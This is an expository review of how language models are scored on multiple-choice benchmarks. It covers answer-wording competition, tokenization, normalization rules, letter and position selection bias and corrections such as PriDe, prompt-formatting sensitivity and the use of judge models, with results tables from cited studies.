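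When the prompt included lettered options and two examples, competition could have changed at most 5% of any instruction-tuned model's predictions on any of the datasets. This result depends on the format, since the model only has to produce a letter. When the researchers scored the text of options written in a sentence, competition could still have affected up to 31% of predictions, with the highest figure for davinci-instruct-beta on MMLU. When the prompt contained only the question, the condition ruled out an effect on fewer than 20% of the questions for every model. Using letters largely solves the problem of synonyms but introduces preferences for particular letters.

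If competition were the main obstacle, moving probability onto the options should have raised accuracy. The table gives the total probability on the answer choices followed by accuracy, both in percent, for CommonsenseQA with one solved example. Random guessing would score 20%.

| Model | Question alone | Options in a sentence | Lettered options |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B (base) | 2 / 57 | 76 / 35 | 97 / 18 |
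| GPT-3 curie (base) | 2 / 52 | 71 / 38 | 99 / 20 |
| GPT-3 davinci (base) | 5 / 63 | 86 / 51 | 98 / 48 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 10 / 69 | 99 / 88 | 100 / 87 |
| text-davinci-003 | 14 / 71 | 93 / 80 | 100 / 79 |

When the prompt included the answer options, OPT and curie put nearly all their probability on the option letters but picked the correct letter no better than chance. When the prompt contained only the question, they put only 2% of their probability on the listed answer strings but ranked those strings correctly more than half the time. FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003 did better when the prompt included the options, although FLAN-T5's training data had included CommonsenseQA.

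High probability mass on the answer choices shows that a model can produce the expected kind of reply, but not that it can pick the correct one. Wiegreffe and colleagues separated these two abilities by showing models the MMLU options without the question. This raised the average mass from 0 to 67%. Adding the question raised the mass by only about 3 percentage points, but it raised accuracy by about 12 points.

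The effect of PMI also depended on the prompt. For text-davinci-003 on MMLU without solved examples, PMI raised accuracy from 45% to 51% when the prompt contained only the question, but lowered it from 64% to 54% when the prompt also listed lettered options. For base models, Wiegreffe and colleagues recommend leaving the options out of the prompt and normalizing the scores. For instruction-tuned models, they recommend including lettered options and not normalizing.

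### One string, several tokenizations

Different token sequences can compete for probability even when they produce the same string. A tokenizer always divides a given text in the same way, but a model can produce that text with other tokens. For example, it could write "bath" followed by "tub" even if the tokenizer has a token for "bathtub". A seven-letter word can be divided in up to 64 ways, and *Broken Tokens?* (2025) notes that the number grows exponentially with the length of the text.

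A string's probability is usually computed from only the tokenization that the tokenizer produces. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that the probabilities of all strings can then add up to less than one, because the model assigns some probability to other tokenizations. The full probability of a string is the sum over all its tokenizations. In principle this is an ideal case of grouping, since we can check whether two token sequences spell the same text without judging their meaning.

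A string usually has too many tokenizations to score them all, so Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) estimated a string's total probability from a sample of them in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* Including the alternatives changed the log probability by no more than 0.5% in most cases, though by more for text with long, complex words. For a string with a log probability of −20, a 0.5% change is 0.1, which makes the string about 10% more probable. Replacing 3 AM with 3:30 AM changed the probability by a factor of 55. Tokenization will therefore rarely determine which answer scores highest, unless two options are almost tied.

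The small probability left to nonstandard tokenizations may still be useful. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) also found that the standard tokenization has nearly all of a string's probability, but reported that the alternatives carry a significant signal. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) cites evidence that using them can improve question answering. The work on canonical encodings instead excludes them by conditioning the model on producing only standard tokenizations, so that the probabilities again add up to one.

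Spaces cause a more practical problem because most tokenizers treat a letter at the start of a line as a different token from the same letter after a space. To deal with such differences, *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) uses consistent formatting and leading spaces in its prompts and repeats the test with several response formats.

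### How evaluators normalize scores now

String scoring is still common for base models, especially during training, because it takes little compute and works before a model can follow instructions. The scoring details can change which model looks better. On ARC-Challenge, one leaderboard that scored the option text gave Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B similar scores, 59.4% and 60.2%. The developer, using questions with lettered options, reported 67.6% and 78.6%.

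Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) collected these figures for *OLMES*, a standard intended to make such scores comparable. They tested four rules on 15 base models: no normalization, division by token count, division by character count, and PMI. For all 15 models, PMI was best on OpenBookQA and division by character count was best on HellaSwag. This matches the pattern in GPT-3, where PMI did well on OpenBookQA and badly on HellaSwag.

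OLMES therefore fixes a rule for each dataset. It uses PMI for OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge. For ARC-Easy, HellaSwag and MMLU, it divides the score by the answer's length in characters. For BoolQ, where every answer is yes or no, it uses the raw score. OLMES also allows questions with lettered options for stronger models. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) makes the same choices for the datasets it shares with OLMES.

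Choosing the rule that gives the highest accuracy makes sense for comparing models, but that rule may not isolate knowledge, because it can also be accurate thanks to some regularity in how people wrote the options. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) used other criteria: whether scores rise steadily during training, differ clearly from guessing and rank models consistently. They tested 26 models with 2 billion parameters and three with 7 to 9 billion, in four European languages.

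Dividing by the number of characters had a slight advantage, winning 55% of its comparisons for the small models. PMI was the best rule for distinguishing the small models' performance from random guessing, with a win rate of 66%, but this fell to 17% for the larger models. There were too few larger models to establish how PMI's performance changes with scale.

Qian and colleagues also found two plausible setups that ranked six Norwegian models in nearly opposite orders. One used unnormalized option text, and the other used letters with character normalization. The setups also differed in several other ways, so normalization may explain only a small part of the difference in rankings.

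Some researchers report more than one score. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives results for both total log probability and average log probability per token, and treats disagreement between them as informative. Comparing the two is an easy first check on whether wording affects a conclusion.

### Scoring several wordings of each answer

Length normalization and PMI still score a single string for each option. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) tested whether such corrections remove the effect of wording. They trained one model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of the same text, using tokenizers that compressed both languages about equally. Both models could learn the same facts if the translation preserved them.

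On ARC-Easy, the English model with 1 billion parameters nevertheless scored 5.3 percentage points higher with raw scoring. Dividing by character count widened the gap to 5.9 points and dividing by token count widened it to 8.0, while PMI reduced it only to 4.4. When the models wrote their own answers, they got 33.1% and 33.2% correct. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the written test also used five solved examples and prompts in each model's own language, and the same changes reduced the gap under raw scoring to about 2 points.

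To remove the rest, Janeiro and colleagues used a method they call ParaEval, in which another model paraphrases every option and each option gets the score of its most probable wording. In a question about identifying minerals, the English model gave the right answer, "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile", a log probability of −28.9. The wrong answer "Weigh the mineral" had the highest score, −11.6. When the right answer was paraphrased as "Streak test", it scored −10.6, which made it the highest-scoring option.

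Paraphrasing can also reveal that a correct answer depended on its wording. The model had correctly preferred "They slow down" to "They speed up", with scores of −9.9 and −12.5. When the answers were reworded in parallel as "Their speed decreases" and "Their speed increases", the scores were −8.2 and −8.1, so the model narrowly preferred the wrong answer. Across ARC-Easy, 102 of the English model's answers changed from wrong to right and 149 from right to wrong.

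The gap between the languages shrank from 2.3 points to 0.3 on ARC-Easy and from 2.7 to 0.5 on MMLU. To avoid comparing two languages, Janeiro and colleagues also trained a model on English text that had been translated into Spanish and back. It scored 2.3 points below the ordinary English model on ARC-Easy, and ParaEval reduced this gap to 0.1. On HellaSwag, ParaEval changed a 4.4-point gap into a 1.3-point gap in the opposite direction. Because the models were trained on nearly the same content, these changes are better evidence that wording affects scores than a rise in a single model's accuracy would be.

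Janeiro and colleagues also found that paraphrasing only the right answer raised accuracy on ARC-Easy by about 8 points. That result is less informative, because the best score among several wordings, including the original, can't be lower than the original's score. Taking the best score for only one option favors that option whether or not the model has learned the answer.

The grouped probability is the sum of the paraphrases' probabilities, but using the highest score among them instead made little difference in practice. On ARC-Easy, the highest score left a language gap of 0.3 points and gave the English model an accuracy of 70.5%, compared with 0.6 points and 71.2% for the sum. Averaging the log probabilities left a gap of 4.8 points, since one awkward paraphrase can pull down the whole average.

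Researchers who use paraphrases must again decide what counts as the same answer. For example, "streak test" names a procedure that the original option describes without naming, and someone might know the name without knowing what the procedure involves. Janeiro and colleagues had fluent speakers check only 20 paraphrases in each language, and the reviewers decided that one paraphrase no longer fitted a question that asked for two terms.

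On four open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, ParaEval reduced the gap between English and Spanish by only 14% to 32%. Much of the remaining gap may be a real difference in the models' ability in each language, because they had not trained on matched texts.

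## Experiments that move answer letters and options

Scoring several paraphrases of every option takes a lot of work, so most tests score the option letters instead. If "whirlpool bath" is option B, the model only has to produce "B", and "bathtub" no longer takes probability from the right answer.

However, a letter means nothing by itself. The model has to select the right option and then produce its letter, and it may favor some letters for reasons unrelated to the options. For example, "A" is also a common English word. Each letter also marks a place in the list, so a model that favors the first option will usually favor "A" as well. Selection bias is a preference for an option because of its letter or position. Grouping strings by meaning can't remove this bias, because it moves probability between answers that differ in meaning.

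### Moving the right answer

A direct test keeps the question and options the same and changes only the position of the right answer. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and 19 open models from the Llama, Vicuna and Falcon families on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MMLU for six of these models, first with the options in their original order and then with every right answer moved to the same letter.

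| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Vicuna 33B | 57.0 | 59.5 | 58.6 | 65.8 | 44.8 |
| Falcon 40B | 51.8 | 46.3 | 45.2 | 64.8 | 47.9 |
| Falcon 40B, instruction-tuned | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

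Llama 30B scores 14 points below GPT-3.5 Turbo when the answer options are in their original order, but 3 points above it when all the right answers are at A.

Different models favored different letters. Even the four original Llama models, which had the same training data, showed no consistent pattern, so the frequency of letters in the training text can't fully explain the bias. Each model did tend to favor the same letters across subjects. Including five solved examples in the prompt usually reduced the bias but could also change its direction. For example, Llama 30B was biased against C without examples and toward it with them.

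Zheng and colleagues measured bias as the standard deviation of a model's recall across the answer letters. Recall for a letter is the percentage of questions the model gets right among those with the right answer at that letter. The standard deviation is zero if the model does equally well at every letter. They used recall rather than counts of how often the model picks each letter because a test may have more right answers at C than at A. On MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and ranged from 4.1 to 28.7 across all 20 models.

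### Letter or position?

In an ordinary list, B is always the second option, so a preference for B could be a preference for the letter or for second place. Zheng and colleagues changed the prompt in two ways to tell these apart. In one, they shuffled the letters so that any letter could appear in any position, as in B, D, A, C. In the other, they removed the letters and had the model choose among the option texts. The table gives the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, with "spread" meaning the standard deviation of the recalls.

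| Prompt | MMLU spread | MMLU accuracy | ARC spread | ARC accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters in order | 5.5 | 67.2 | 3.3 | 84.3 |
| Letters shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9 | 3.7 | 80.3 |
| No letters | 1.0 | 66.7 | 0.6 | 84.9 |

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, shuffling the letters left the bias almost unchanged, and removing them nearly eliminated it. This suggests that the model is mostly biased toward certain letters, not certain positions. Across all 20 models, removing the letters lowered the spread by an average of 5 to 6 points on each dataset. Llama 2 13B on MMLU was one of the exceptions. Its spread rose from 7.5 to 9.6, so its letter and position biases may have partly cancelled out.

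With the letters removed, Zheng and colleagues had to score the open models on the text of each option, dividing the score by the option's length, instead of on a single letter. Some of the fall in bias may therefore come from the new scoring rule. The result for GPT-3.5 Turbo is less open to this objection, because the model wrote out its chosen option.

Leaving out the letters brings back the competition between wordings, so it is not a good general remedy. It lowered average accuracy by 2 points on MMLU, 3 on ARC and 7 on CommonsenseQA when the prompt had no solved examples, but raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points when it had five. It didn't help to tell GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options were in random order and that it should consider them without bias. The spread on MMLU rose slightly, to 6.1.

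### Dividing out the letter preference

Zheng and colleagues proposed a correction called PriDe, short for debiasing with prior estimation. It assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to a product:

P(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × belief(option at that letter)

The prior is the model's preference for the letter, including any preference for its place in the list. The belief is the probability the model would give the option if it had no such preference. PriDe also assumes that reordering the options changes neither the prior for a letter nor the belief in an option.

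To estimate the prior, the experimenter asks the same question in four orders, moving the options along one place each time, so that every option appears once at every letter. Averaging the log probability of each letter over the four orders gives

average log P(letter) = log prior(letter) + constant

The constant is the same for every letter because each letter is paired with the same four options. Raising *e* to the power of each average and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the prior.

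Take the question about how nitrogen passes from the atmosphere to the lithosphere, with invented numbers. Suppose the model's belief is 0.5 for lightning, 0.2 for condensation, 0.2 for air pollution and 0.1 for cellular respiration, and its prior is 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for A to D. The experimenter can see neither set of numbers, only these probabilities:

| Options at A, B, C, D | A | B | C | D |
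|---|---|---|---|---|
| condensation, respiration, pollution, lightning | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| respiration, pollution, lightning, condensation | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| pollution, lightning, condensation, respiration | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| lightning, condensation, respiration, pollution | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

In the first order, the model wrongly picks condensation, which is at the letter with the highest prior. Averaging the logarithms down each column and converting back gives 0.34, 0.26, 0.17 and 0.09. Rescaling these to sum to one gives 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which is the prior. Dividing the first row by the prior gives 1, 0.5, 1 and 2.5, which rescale to 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. These four numbers equal the model's beliefs, and lightning now has the highest probability.

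PMI also divides by a kind of prior, but the prior probability of a word such as "water" can reflect how often it is a right answer. If the test's author placed the right answers at random, the prior probability of a letter contains no such information, so removing it loses less information about the right answer.

To limit computation, PriDe asks only a small sample of the questions four times, such as 5%. It averages the priors from this sample and divides the answer probabilities for the remaining questions by that average, without using the correct answers. Priors estimated on one subject worked reasonably well on others, although accuracy could drop slightly when the subjects were very different. The correction can also increase bias when there is little to remove. For Llama 2 70B on ARC, it raised the spread from 2.3 to 5.2 points.

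### Averaging over orders and using blank questions

A simpler correction is to ask the question in several orders and average the probabilities each option receives. In the example, lightning gets 0.25, 0.45, 0.54 and 0.67. These average 0.48, the highest of any option but slightly below the belief of 0.5. A stronger letter preference brings the options' averages closer together, and a model that always answered "A" would give every option an average of exactly 0.25. Averaging therefore treats the options evenly but may not recover how strongly the model favors one of them.

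Contextual calibration, which Zhao, Wallace and colleagues introduced in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), estimates the prior without using any real questions. The experimenter replaces the question with an uninformative text such as "N/A", records the probabilities of the possible answers, and divides the probabilities for real questions by them. *SCOPE* (Jeong, Kim and Whangbo, 2025) reports that this improved GPT-3's performance by about 5 percentage points on average. If the uninformative prompt in the example gave 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the correction would be the same as PriDe's. But if the model's preference appeared only with real options, contextual calibration would change nothing and the answer would still be condensation.

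| Method | Model runs for 1,000 four-option questions | Effects that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Single order | 1,000 | All letter and position preferences |
| Contextual calibration, one blank prompt | 1,001 | Preferences that appear only with real options |
| PriDe, 5% sample | 1,150 | Preferences that differ between questions |
| Average of four rotations | 4,000 | Effects of which options are next to each other |
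| Average of all orders | 24,000 | Flattening of the probabilities |

In Zheng and colleagues' experiments on ARC, the average spread was about 11 points without correction, 5 with PriDe and 2 with four rotations. Accuracy rose by 1.3 points with PriDe and by 5.7 with rotations. Part of the gain from rotations probably comes from combining four predictions, which can cancel errors unrelated to the letters.

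Zheng and colleagues also report that the rotations lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's average top probability on MMLU from 0.86 to 0.41. A plain average over the rotations could hardly produce such a large drop. The model was right on about two-thirds of the questions, so with an average top probability of 0.86, the right options alone should have averaged more than 0.5. The 0.41 figure may include an extra rescaling step, so it would be unwise to treat it as the model's corrected confidence.

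Neighboring options have a small but measurable effect. Jeong and colleagues found that when Claude 3 Haiku made a mistake, it chose the wrong option most similar to the right one 43.6% of the time if the two were adjacent and 33.4% if they were apart. Its accuracy hardly changed between the two arrangements.

Jeong and colleagues prefer to correct the test itself. They estimate a model's position preferences from many blank prompts, then tend to put right answers in the positions it favors less. This makes lucky guesses rarer, but it can go too far. Random placement is already fair on average, because a model that knew nothing would score 25% whatever its preferences. With the prior from the example, that model would score only 19% if the chance of the right answer being in each position were inversely proportional to the model's preference for that position.

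### Surveys and the letter A

A survey question may have no right answer, so selection bias can look like an opinion. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) tested 43 models, ranging from one with 110 million parameters to GPT-4, on 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau sends to households. The questions covered topics such as sex, health insurance and employment. The researchers rescaled the probabilities of the option letters to sum to one, as others had done to study which social groups' opinions a model reflects.

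People's answers vary much more on some questions than on others. Americans split about evenly when asked their sex, but most answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. The base models' answers to these two questions had similar entropy. Entropy depended mainly on model size and hardly on the question.

When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues shuffled the answer options, every model they tested chose "A" substantially more often than chance. This bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, some of which chose "A" almost regardless of the options. Instruction tuning didn't noticeably reduce it.

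The researchers suspected that small models favor "A" because it is a common first word in English sentences. They tested this by replacing the label "B" with "I", an even more common first word, and the models then preferred "I" to "A". This is good evidence for the explanation in small models, but the varied preferences that Zheng and colleagues found in larger models must have another cause.

In a further test, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues shuffled letters and positions independently, collecting 3,000 responses from each model to each question. Most questions showed statistically significant letter and position biases, and the letter bias was usually stronger. Using letters with similar frequencies, such as R, S and N, reduced the letter bias somewhat but increased the position bias.

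Averaged over the option orders, the base models' probabilities were nearly equal across the options for every question. The instruction-tuned models' answers varied more between questions but were still closer to an even split than to the answers of the US population or any state. GPT-4's answers were the most similar to people's, but they were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

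An even split after averaging doesn't mean that a model has balanced views. Suppose one model always answers "A" to a question with two options, and another gives both options a probability of 0.5 in either order. The averaged answers of both have an entropy of 1 bit. To tell the models apart, one can calculate

H(averaged answer) = average H(answer in one order) + I(answer; order)

where I is the mutual information between the answer and the order, or how much the order reveals about the answer. For the model that always answers "A", the terms on the right are 0 and 1 bit, so all the variation comes from the order. For the other model, they are 1 bit and 0. The small models in the survey were closer to the first case. Many of the larger base models were closer to the second, since their answers were nearly even before any averaging.

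A model whose answers are close to evenly split can also appear to have political sympathies. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, a 2023 study by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, found that base models were most aligned with people who had lower incomes, held moderate views, or were Protestant or Catholic. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that these groups' answers were the closest to an even split among the income, ideology and religion groups respectively. A model that chose at random would therefore seem to agree with them most. This is a serious problem for studies that use forced choices to measure a model's values, but the result applies only to answers read from letter probabilities, which may differ from what the model would write in full.

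### The space before the letter

Even when the letters and options stay in place, experimenters commonly read a letter's probability in one of two ways. Many prompts end with "Answer:", and the model continues with a space and a letter. A letter with a space before it is usually a different token from the bare letter. An experimenter can therefore end the prompt at the colon and compare the tokens that include the space, or put the space in the prompt and compare the bare letters, and the text on the screen is the same either way.

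*Mind the Gap* (Sanz-Guerrero et al., 2025) compared the two methods on 15 open models. On MMLU, all the models were more accurate when the token included the space. Most gains were less than 2 points, but the largest difference on any dataset was 11.7 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B. The choice also changed which model ranked first on MMLU, from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with bare letters to Qwen 2.5 72B when the token included the space.

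Calibration usually improved too. Expected calibration error fell from 2.6% to 0.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 7.4% to 1.7% for the base version of Gemma 3 4B, but it rose from 3.9% to 4.9% for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. A plausible reason for the general improvement is that the tokenizer normally joins the space to the letter, so a prompt that ends with a separate space is unlike most of the training text. Alternative tokenizations add little to a string's total probability, but a prompt that ends this way forces the model to continue from one.

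Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues say that the space matters more than the order of the options. For Llama 3.1 8B, six option orders gave accuracies from 61.1% to 62.1% with bare letters, and including the space added 1.5 to 2.5 points in each order. But random shuffling is a weak test of selection bias because it leaves the right answers spread over all four letters, so gains at a letter the model favors offset losses at the others. Moving every right answer to the same letter, as Zheng and colleagues did, would show the bias much more clearly.

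The space made no difference when the options were labeled with numbers, because the tokenizer keeps a space and a digit separate. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote out its reasoning before answering, including the space raised its accuracy by only 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

### How a model connects a letter to its option

Symbol binding is the step of matching an option's content to its letter. A model that fails at this step can give the wrong letter even when it can produce the right answer in words. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) built a test that requires almost only symbol binding. Each prompt contains a sentence such as "Corn is yellow", a question about the color of corn, and four colors labeled with letters. Every model they tested could name the color when there were no options, so any errors on the lettered version came from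 the format.

Many of the models were perfect or nearly perfect on this color task but much worse on MMLU and HellaSwag, so most of their errors on those tests weren't failures of binding. The researchers also tracked Olmo 7B through its training. Its accuracy on the color task rose from near chance to almost 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 steps. Before then, its letter probabilities would have been a poor measure of what it had learned.

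The researchers used activation patching to find where binding happens. They ran the same question twice, with the right answer at A in one run and at B in the other. They copied the model's hidden state at the last token from the second run into the first, one layer at a time, to see which layer's state changed the prediction from A to B. In the instruction-tuned Olmo 7B, which has 32 layers, the prediction changed when they copied the state at layer 24. Most of this effect came from a single attention head, a component that copies information from earlier parts of the text. Later layers raised the probability of the chosen letter.

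Unusual labels required an extra step. When the options were labeled Q, Z, R and X, the Olmo model's intermediate layers first favored A, B, C or D, although none of these letters was in the prompt. At layer 29, the model switched abruptly to the labels in the prompt. A small Qwen model made the same switch at layer 23 of 28. In the ordinary format, it also favored A early on, but this preference had mostly disappeared a few layers later.

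These observations make a separate prior for letters plausible, since a network can favor familiar labels before it has used the prompt to select one. They don't establish that this prior causes the errors in other experiments, because Wiegreffe and colleagues traced only questions that the models answered correctly. However, the scores of the four letters were closer together on harder datasets, even in models that were good at matching letters to options, so a small preference for one letter can decide the answer.

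### The bias in recent models

Selection bias is smaller in large recent models, but some still show it. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that on MMLU the bias decreased markedly with model size. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it in almost all the models tested. Solved examples made it worse in some models, including DeepSeek V3.2, but barely affected it in GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V4.

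The benefit of reasoning seems to be recent. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that reasoning lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's spread only from 5.5 to 4.5 points on MMLU and didn't lower it on ARC. Once a model has written a clear conclusion, choosing the letter should be little more than copying, so reasoning probably helps most when the model reasons well.

Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues moved the right answer to each of the four positions in a test of teaching knowledge (*Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, 2025). Some models did worse when the right answer was at D. The average over the four positions was still very close to the ordinary score, because the original test had about the same number of right answers at each letter. A balanced test can therefore measure a model's overall accuracy well even if individual answers depend on the order of the options.

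*One Bias After Another* (2026) measured the standard deviation, in percentage points, of reward models' accuracy across the four answer positions. Reward models score replies during the training of other models. GSM8K-MC is a multiple-choice version of a set of school mathematics problems.

| Reward model | MMLU | GSM8K-MC |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 15.0 | 27.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 1.4 | 17.2 |
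| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 2.0 | 7.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 5.3 | 10.8 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 0.8 | 7.6 |

The three models with 8 billion parameters had a spread of about 1 to 5 points on MMLU and 8 to 11 on the mathematics problems. Low bias on one dataset therefore doesn't guarantee low bias on another. These models score whole replies, so the figures don't translate directly into letter probabilities, but the bias could still affect training if an answer's position influences its reward.

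### Does the bias matter only when the model is unsure?

A letter preference may merely break ties. If a model can't determine the answer, it still has to pick one, and picking A is no worse than picking at random. There is some evidence for this, because the answers that PriDe changed were mostly ones with low confidence. On MMLU, it changed 4% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers. Their average probability had been 0.46, compared with 0.86 for all answers.

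However, averaging over four orders of the options changed 15% of the answers, and the changed answers had an average probability of 0.63 before averaging. When Jeong and colleagues put the right answers only in positions the model tended not to choose, Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on MMLU fell from 67% to 53%. On a substantial share of questions, a model can therefore find the right answer in one order and miss it in another, so it is doing more than guessing but does not know the answer securely.

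The bias can also distort a probability without changing the answer. Suppose a model's belief favors the right option over its only serious rival by 20 to 1, and its prior favors the letter A over D by 4 to 1. If the right option is at D and the rival at A, the odds fall to 5 to 1, a probability of 0.83. If the two swap places, the odds rise to 80 to 1, or 0.99. The model is right both times, but a rule that sends every answer below 0.9 to a human reviewer would send only the first.

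Uncertain answers also matter most for oversight. A model that has no information about a question but has a strong bias toward the letter A will give "A" a high probability, and a reviewer will mistake that bias for confidence in the answer. Running the question once more with the options in a different order would reveal the bias.

### When order carries information

Another objection is that the order of the options can be a legitimate clue. If a test writer puts 40% of the right answers at C, a preference for C improves the score, and dividing out that preference makes the predictions worse. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that models also placed right answers unevenly when asked to write multiple-choice questions, and that some larger models did so more strongly than smaller ones. As models write more tests, a preference for certain letters could improve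 scores on them.

Question writers' habits in placing correct answers don't explain the bias that Zheng and colleagues measured. The bias remained about the same when they shuffled the options at random, which removes any information in the order. A preference for C that matched a writer's habits would also contain no information about the subject of the question. Someone who only wants to predict the answer key should keep such a preference, but someone who wants to know how certain the model is about chemistry should remove it.

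Some options depend on their order. "All of the above" makes sense only at the end, and "both A and B" becomes wrong if the other options move. Income brackets and scales from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" have a natural sequence, and a shuffled version may be harder to read. Reversing a scale is less disruptive than shuffling it. If an option refers to other options, the experimenter has to rewrite the references or leave the question out.

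## Experiments that reword the prompt or change the readout

Besides the option letters, an experimenter chooses the instruction, punctuation, line breaks and readout. None of these choices should affect what a model knows about chemistry or geography. Some researchers have reworded the prompt to see how much the score changes. Others have compared several readouts of the same model to find out how much of the change comes from the model's answers and how much from the way the experimenter reads them.

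### Changing only the punctuation

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, tested how much accuracy changes when only the formatting of a prompt changes. They wrote a small grammar that generates equivalent formats by varying the capitalization of a label, the separator after it ("Passage: " or "Passage - "), the spacing between parts of the prompt, and the numbering of a list. They measured the change in accuracy as the spread, which is the accuracy with the best format minus the accuracy with the worst.

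Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions would take 320,000 runs for a single task, so Sclar and colleagues built a search method called FormatSpread. It keeps a running estimate of each format's accuracy and its uncertainty. In each round, it draws a random value from every estimate and tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions, so promising formats get most of the tests. Half the runs go to finding the best format and half to finding the worst. With about 51,000 runs, FormatSpread came within one point of the true spread, while dividing the runs evenly among the formats came within four.

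Across 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks with ten random formats each, the median spread in accuracy was 7.5 percentage points. The largest was 76 points, for Llama 2 13B. In one task, the model had to say whether a passage concerned a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion. Replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised accuracy from 4% to 83%.

Random guessing among four labels would score about 25%, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the 4% score. More likely, the colons pushed the model toward one wrong label on nearly every passage, much as a bias toward one letter would. The score came from ranking the probabilities of the valid labels, so unreadable replies can't explain it either.

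The measured effect of formatting depended on the readout. When Sclar and colleagues ranked the labels by probability, 11% of single formatting changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points, compared with 24% when they required the written output to begin with the expected answer.

No format was best for every model. *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (2024) found that one version of GPT-3.5 scored 59.7% on MMLU with JSON prompts and 50.0% with Markdown prompts, while one version of GPT-4 scored 73.9% with JSON and 81.2% with Markdown. An experimenter who uses one format for all models may therefore favor some of them by accident.

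Both studies used models from 2023, and researchers disagree about how far the results still apply. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) argues that the instability persists in larger models, but one of its main examples, a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts, comes from Llama 2 70B, also a 2023 model. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, tested 50 open models and found that larger size, supervised fine-tuning and solved examples reduced sensitivity. The two positions are compatible because larger models can be less sensitive to prompts and still be unstable.

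Qin and colleagues measured sensitivity inside the model, using the joint effects of groups of input words on the output. These effects sometimes changed greatly even when the output stayed the same. Such changes may matter for understanding the network, but they are weak evidence of uncertainty about an answer that stays the same.

### Replacing the scoring rule with a judge

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked in *Flaw or Artifact?* whether prompt sensitivity comes from the models or from the scoring rules. They tested seven instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Ministral 8B, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Three of their six benchmarks were multiple-choice: ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and GPQA Diamond (very hard science questions). The other three required free answers: NarrativeQA (questions about stories), MATH (mathematics problems) and SimpleQA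 (short factual questions).

Hua and colleagues used GPT-4o to help write 12 prompt templates, which varied the instruction, the option labels and the way of asking for an answer. They scored the models in two ways. The first used fixed rules. For multiple choice, they compared the likelihoods of the options, which was possible only for the four open models. For NarrativeQA, they counted the words that the reply shared with the reference answer, and for MATH, they extracted the final expression. In the second, a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, decided whether the model's written reply matched the correct answer in meaning. SimpleQA had no fixed rule, so only the judge scored it.

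On ARC-Challenge, likelihood scoring gave Gemma 2 an accuracy of anywhere from 25% to 90%, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The lowest figure is about what guessing would give. With the judge, the average was 90% and the standard deviation was 0.005, or half a percentage point. (Hua and colleagues also report a range of 0.17 for the judged accuracy. Twelve values with that range must have a standard deviation of at least 0.035, so the range is probably a misprint.)

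The judge also made the ranking of the models more stable. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates for the four open models. A value of 1 means every template ranks the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

| Benchmark | Likelihood scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

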